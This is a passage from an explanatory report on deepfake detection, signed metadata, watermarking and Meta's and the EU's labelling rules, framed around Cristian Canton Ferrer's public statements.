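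His most specific proposal was to build defences that can learn quickly from even a few examples of a new attack. He cited a 2020 paper by Yang and colleagues on generating faces from a single example. He probably meant that a platform could catch one fake of a new kind, generate many similar ones, and train its detector on them. This shortens the time a forger has before the platform catches up, but somebody must first notice the new fake, and on the eve of an election that could happen too late.

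### Facebook's rules in 2020

In January 2020, Facebook announced a policy of removing AI-made videos that were likely to mislead viewers into thinking someone had said words they never said, with an exception for parody and satire. The policy did not cover edits made without AI, such as slowing down a speech, so forgers could easily switch to those. Facebook could still send such videos to fact-checkers and show them to fewer people.

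Halevy and colleagues noted that few pictures and videos on social media are unedited, if only because phones improve the colours and people use beauty filters. They summarised Facebook's standards as forbidding manipulated media made "with the intent to deceive", but observed that even human inspectors find intent very hard to determine. Satire can become deceptive, with no change to the picture or video, when somebody reposts it without the context that shows it is a joke.

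The Friedrich Naumann Foundation (2020), a German liberal political foundation, objected that Facebook and Twitter had written different rules for themselves and that private companies should not define freedom of expression. A law could have made the rules uniform and given them more legitimacy, but moderators would still have had to work out what each poster intended.

### Open or secret detectors

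The contest's winners released their code, but Facebook kept the detector for its own platform secret so that forgers could not study it, as Schroepfer explained in 2020. In a brief slide on the choice between publishing and secrecy, Canton Ferrer recommended neither. His one argument for secrecy was that it works as well as the company can keep the secret, and his argument against it was the risk of underestimating the adversary. He presented publication as risky too, citing research in which attackers defeated two open-source detectors.

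The argument for keeping detectors secret is that forgers who have a copy can test their fakes on it in private until one gets through. Leibowicz and colleagues calculated that even a detector that is 99.9 percent accurate would let a fake through after an average of 1,000 slightly different attempts. This assumes that each attempt has the same independent chance of success and that nobody stops the forger. A platform can count attempts and block accounts on its own service, but it can't do this once forgers have a published copy. Halevy and colleagues likewise held that some protective methods must remain confidential because bad actors could weaponize them.

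Secrecy offers less protection than it seems, however, because a platform reveals information whenever it uses its detector. If it removes a fake immediately, the forger learns which version failed. Leibowicz and colleagues suggested that delaying the response would reveal less, but the fake would then stay online for longer, which would be a mistake with a video of a candidate on election eve. Secrecy also does not make a detector better at recognising unfamiliar fakes, and difficulty with these was the main weakness that the contest had exposed.

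Openness has a stronger case than secrecy where independent checking matters. Outside researchers can find and report flaws in a published detector, whereas the first outsider to find a flaw in a secret one may be a forger. A tool that only Facebook may use also doesn't help the journalists and fact-checkers whom the Partnership on AI wanted detectors to reach. Because Facebook kept its in-house detector secret, outsiders could not test how often it missed a fake or wrongly flagged a genuine video.

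Between these positions, Leibowicz and colleagues recommended "goldilocks exposure", which meant sharing neither too much nor too little. A few trusted organisations would have the strongest detectors, and vetted journalists and civil-society groups could run a limited number of queries on weaker ones. Researchers could publish a detector's design without the trained model, so that a forger would need data, skill and computing power to rebuild it. The proposal was based on informed judgement from three workshops and a review with ten experts, and nobody had tested it in practice.

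For a large platform, the compromise is more convincing than either extreme. It hinders the many forgers who depend on other people's tools, and it gives at least some outsiders a way to check suspicious videos. A state intelligence service could still steal a password or build its own copy. Leibowicz and colleagues also worried that journalists in poorer countries would be left out, because few organisations there have the money to vet and train users.

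## What has he said about provenance and generative AI?

Canton Ferrer has no known public position on provenance. He appears to have said nothing publicly about watermarks, labels or signed metadata, even though by 2024 he headed Responsible AI at a company that was starting to label AI-made images.

The most likely place for a statement about provenance is his Milan keynote, "Deep Fakes: quo vadis?". The abstract mentions "key milestones, challenges, and innovations", which could include provenance but doesn't indicate a preference between it and detection. No recording, slides or attendee's notes seem to be available. The setting is only weak evidence of what he said. The deepfake track at TWYN covered ways to detect fake images and to explain and evaluate detectors, and its list of topics did not include provenance. Three months earlier in Seattle, he spoke right after the leading teams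 in a European deepfake detection challenge, according to DFAD's *Program*. He probably discussed detection on both occasions, but this doesn't show whether he thought detection was enough.

Another version of his biography, UPF's *Canton Ferrer, Cristian*, doesn't mention labels among his work on transparency at Meta. Meta's labelling decisions are therefore evidence of the company's views, not his.

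### The interviews of 2025 and 2026

When Ara suggested to him in June 2025 that Europe had fallen behind in AI, Canton Ferrer replied that it had "a very interesting regulatory framework". He said that other parts of the world were laxer because they wanted to win the race, and that he preferred to take a little longer and do it right. He was about to join a public European institute, so he could be expected to speak somewhat warmly of Europe's approach. Even so, his answer contrasted with the position of his old employer, which refused a month later to sign the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI models. He did not mention deepfakes or the EU's rules on marking them.

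His next notable interview, in the Spanish newspaper elDiario.es, was about larger dangers. *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta* (del Castillo, 2026) quotes him in its headline, "No nos va a matar a todos" ("It's not going to kill us all"). Canton Ferrer said it was "too premature" to claim that AI would kill everyone, and that the real risk was misuse by "actors with bad intentions".

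He was probably answering Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old engineer who had just left Anthropic and had also worked at OpenAI. Six days earlier, del Castillo (2026) had reported in *Un ingeniero de Anthropic dimite y denuncia que las empresas de IA* Coxon's charge that both companies had relaxed their safety protocols under pressure to keep advancing. According to Público's *Dimite un ingeniero de Anthropic y OpenAI* (2026), Coxon warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The timing and wording fit, but the interview's headline and summary mention neither Coxon nor deepfakes.

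The emphasis on misuse matches his 2020 slides. If people with bad intentions are the main risk, a platform can't rely on provenance marks alone, because those people have the most reason to choose a generator that leaves no mark or to remove the mark afterwards. He is not known to have drawn this conclusion.

### How signed metadata works and fails

Under the C2PA standard, a camera or generator writes statements about the file, such as the time and device, or the fact that an AI model produced it. It then computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anybody alters the file's data, and stores it with the statements. Finally, it signs the bundle with a secret key, which a certificate links to a company or product.

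To check the file, a platform computes the hash again and compares it with the signed one. It then confirms the signature with the public key that matches the secret one, and checks that it trusts the certificate's issuer. If someone crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a second signed record that refers to the first, so a viewer can follow the file's history.

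The record often disappears in ordinary use. Screenshots drop it, and many platforms discard the metadata when they compress and resize uploads. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a video from OpenAI's generator Sora, with its signed record attached, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, in a description they had to open. A forger can also avoid the record by running an openly available model on their own computer.

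A valid signature can be misleading too. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a user showed that the multiple-exposure mode could put a genuine signature on an image from elsewhere. A forger can also try photographing a screen, which is simpler and can be done with any camera that signs its images.

The standard also does little against a real picture with a false caption. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Event Recap* reports that Renée DiResta, a researcher on online manipulation, called C2PA credentials valuable. But she said they don't address content taken out of context, or people's habit of sharing whatever suits their identity, accurate or not. The event's host promotes the C2PA standard, so it had no reason to exaggerate the limits.

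### How watermarks work and fail

A watermark is embedded in the pixels or sound, so it can survive when the metadata is gone. Meta's best-known research on the subject is Stable Signature, which Pierre Fernandez and colleagues at Meta and the French institute Inria published in 2023. Canton Ferrer did not co-write it.

They began by training two neural networks together, one to hide a message of 48 bits (ones and zeros) in a picture and the other to read it back after cropping, compression and similar damage. They then set the first network aside and adjusted the last stage of an image generator, the part that produces the pixels, until the second network found the same 48 bits in every image the generator produced. This made the watermark part of the model, whereas in the original release of Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, watermarking was a separate step that a user could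 switch off by deleting one line of code.

A checker doesn't need all 48 bits to match. On an unmarked picture, each bit that the reader returns has about an even chance of matching by luck. If the checker asks for at least 41 matches, the chance of a false alarm is

$$P = \frac{1}{2^{48}}\sum_{i=41}^{48}\binom{48}{i} \approx 3\times 10^{-7}$$

or about three in ten million. A marked picture can lose seven bits to compression and the checker will still recognise it. The calculation assumes that the bits behave like independent coin tosses on unmarked pictures, which a company has to confirm on real ones. Fernandez and colleagues reported that they could recognise more than 90 percent of marked pictures that someone had cropped to a tenth of their area, with fewer than one false alarm in a million.

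Deliberate attacks are harder to resist than cropping. A forger can add noise to a marked picture and have a second generator redraw it, which may remove the message with little visible change. Anyone with a copy of the original generator can retrain it until it stops adding the mark. A forger can also copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph, so that an embarrassing picture looks AI-generated. Publishing the watermark reader makes these attacks easier, just as publishing a detector makes attacks on it easier.

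The two kinds of mark can be used together. The hidden message may be an identifier for a copy of the signed record in an online database. If a platform has stripped the metadata, a checker can still read the identifier and retrieve the record.

### Marks and detectors together

Provenance helps most with unfamiliar kinds of fake, where detectors are weakest. Checking for a signature or watermark doesn't depend on how realistic the picture is, so it works as soon as a new generator is released, provided its maker adds one.

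A signature can also show a journalist which company's key signed the file. A detector often gives only a yes or no, which is hard to trust, as a forensics researcher pointed out in RSIP Vision's *WACV 2024 Daily* (2024).

| | Signed metadata | Watermark | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| New generator that takes part | Works at once | Works at once | May need new training data |
| Generator outside the scheme | No result | No result | A score, sometimes wrong |
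| Recompression by a platform | Often removes it | Often leaves it readable | Makes the score less reliable |
| Forger's simplest attack | Take a screenshot | Redraw the picture with another model | Adjust the picture until the score drops |

Watermarks could help platforms catch more fakes. In the example of a million videos with 100 fakes, the best entry in the SAFE contest would catch 66 of the fakes if the clips had been processed, and it would raise about 180,000 false alarms. If 60 of the fakes still carried their generator's watermark, a platform that checked for it first would find those 60 with almost no false alarms. The detector would then catch about 26 of the other 40, for a total of 86.

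False alarms, however, would stay at about 180,000, because the genuine videos would still be unmarked. If nine in ten genuine videos carried a valid camera signature and the platform exempted these from the detector, false alarms would fall to about 18,000. But people would need far more signing cameras than they now own, and forgers would have a strong motive to use one to film a fake playing on a screen.

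The Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler, which supports the C2PA specification, wants to shift effort towards marking content, so that trust is established when the content is created rather than after a deepfake appears, according to its FBK Magazine. This is a sensible aim for cameras and commercial generators. But the plan also includes AI tools to detect manipulated content, and it needs them because rules for marking new files don't cover old files or those from uncooperative sources.

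### Meta's labels

Meta adopted both methods while Canton Ferrer headed Responsible AI. On 6 February 2024 Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, announced that Facebook, Instagram and Threads would label images in which Meta found standard marks of AI generation. He expected Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe, Midjourney and Shutterstock to add such marks. Meta already put visible labels, watermarks and metadata on realistic images from its own generator. It had no comparable signals for video and audio from other companies, so it required users to declare realistic AI-made clips. Clegg said Meta was also working on classifiers for AI-generated content without marks.

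A day earlier the Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its moderation, had criticised the company's 2020 rule on manipulated media. The case concerned real footage of President Biden, edited without AI to make him appear to touch his adult granddaughter inappropriately. The Board agreed that the video could stay up because the rule did not cover it, but called the rule incoherent because of such gaps. It wanted Meta to extend the rule to audio and to content showing people doing things they had not done, however it was made, and to prefer labels to removal where the content broke no other rule.

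Meta accepted most of this in April 2024. Monika Bickert, its head of content policy, agreed that the old approach was too narrow and announced that "Made with AI" labels would start in May. From July, Meta would no longer remove videos just for being manipulated.

The labels soon annoyed photographers, who found them on real photographs they had retouched. Editing programs had correctly recorded the use of an AI tool, perhaps to remove a speck, and Meta had treated that record as a description of the whole picture. In July the company changed the wording to "AI info", and in September it moved the label into a menu when an image had only been edited with AI. These changes were fairer to photographers, but the move also made the label easier to miss on a real photograph with one deceptive edit.

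Video and audio remained the larger gap. In June 2025, the month Canton Ferrer moved to Barcelona, the Board ruled on an audio clip that purported to be of two politicians in Iraqi Kurdistan planning to rig an election. Meta told the Board that it could automatically identify and label only still images. The Board found this hard to justify for a company with Meta's resources and asked it to label every copy of a manipulated item once it had labelled one. In March 2026, after an AI-generated video of supposed war damage in Israel, the Board again criticised Meta's dependence on users' own declarations. The criticism is sound, because a system that relies on declarations will label honest users' harmless clips and miss forgeries.

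### The European duty to mark

Transparency is central to the European Union's response to deepfakes, according to Mesa's legal introduction, *How to combat deepfakes and other synthetic content (I)*. Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that supply generators to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. The marks must be effective, reliable and robust as far as is technically feasible. Tools that make only standard edits are exempt. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to large companies.

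A code of practice, which companies may choose to sign, sets out techniques for meeting the duty. Its first draft, from December 2025, stated that no single kind of mark was sufficient and called for signed metadata together with an invisible watermark. It also called for suppliers to provide a free way to check for their marks, which would help because each company's watermark needs its own reader.

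The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a shorter delay, to 2 December 2026. On that timetable, the duty has only just begun to apply to the older generators, so it is too early to know how well suppliers are complying.

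The same article separately requires people and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act's definition of deepfakes includes false pictures of places and events, and the disclosure rule is lighter for art and satire. The duty does not apply to personal, non-professional use. A teenager who makes fake videos of his schoolmates therefore has no duty under the Act to label them, although the company that supplied his generator must mark its output. If he uses an open model he downloaded years ago, his videos may carry no mark, and the school would have to rely on a detector or other evidence of who made them.
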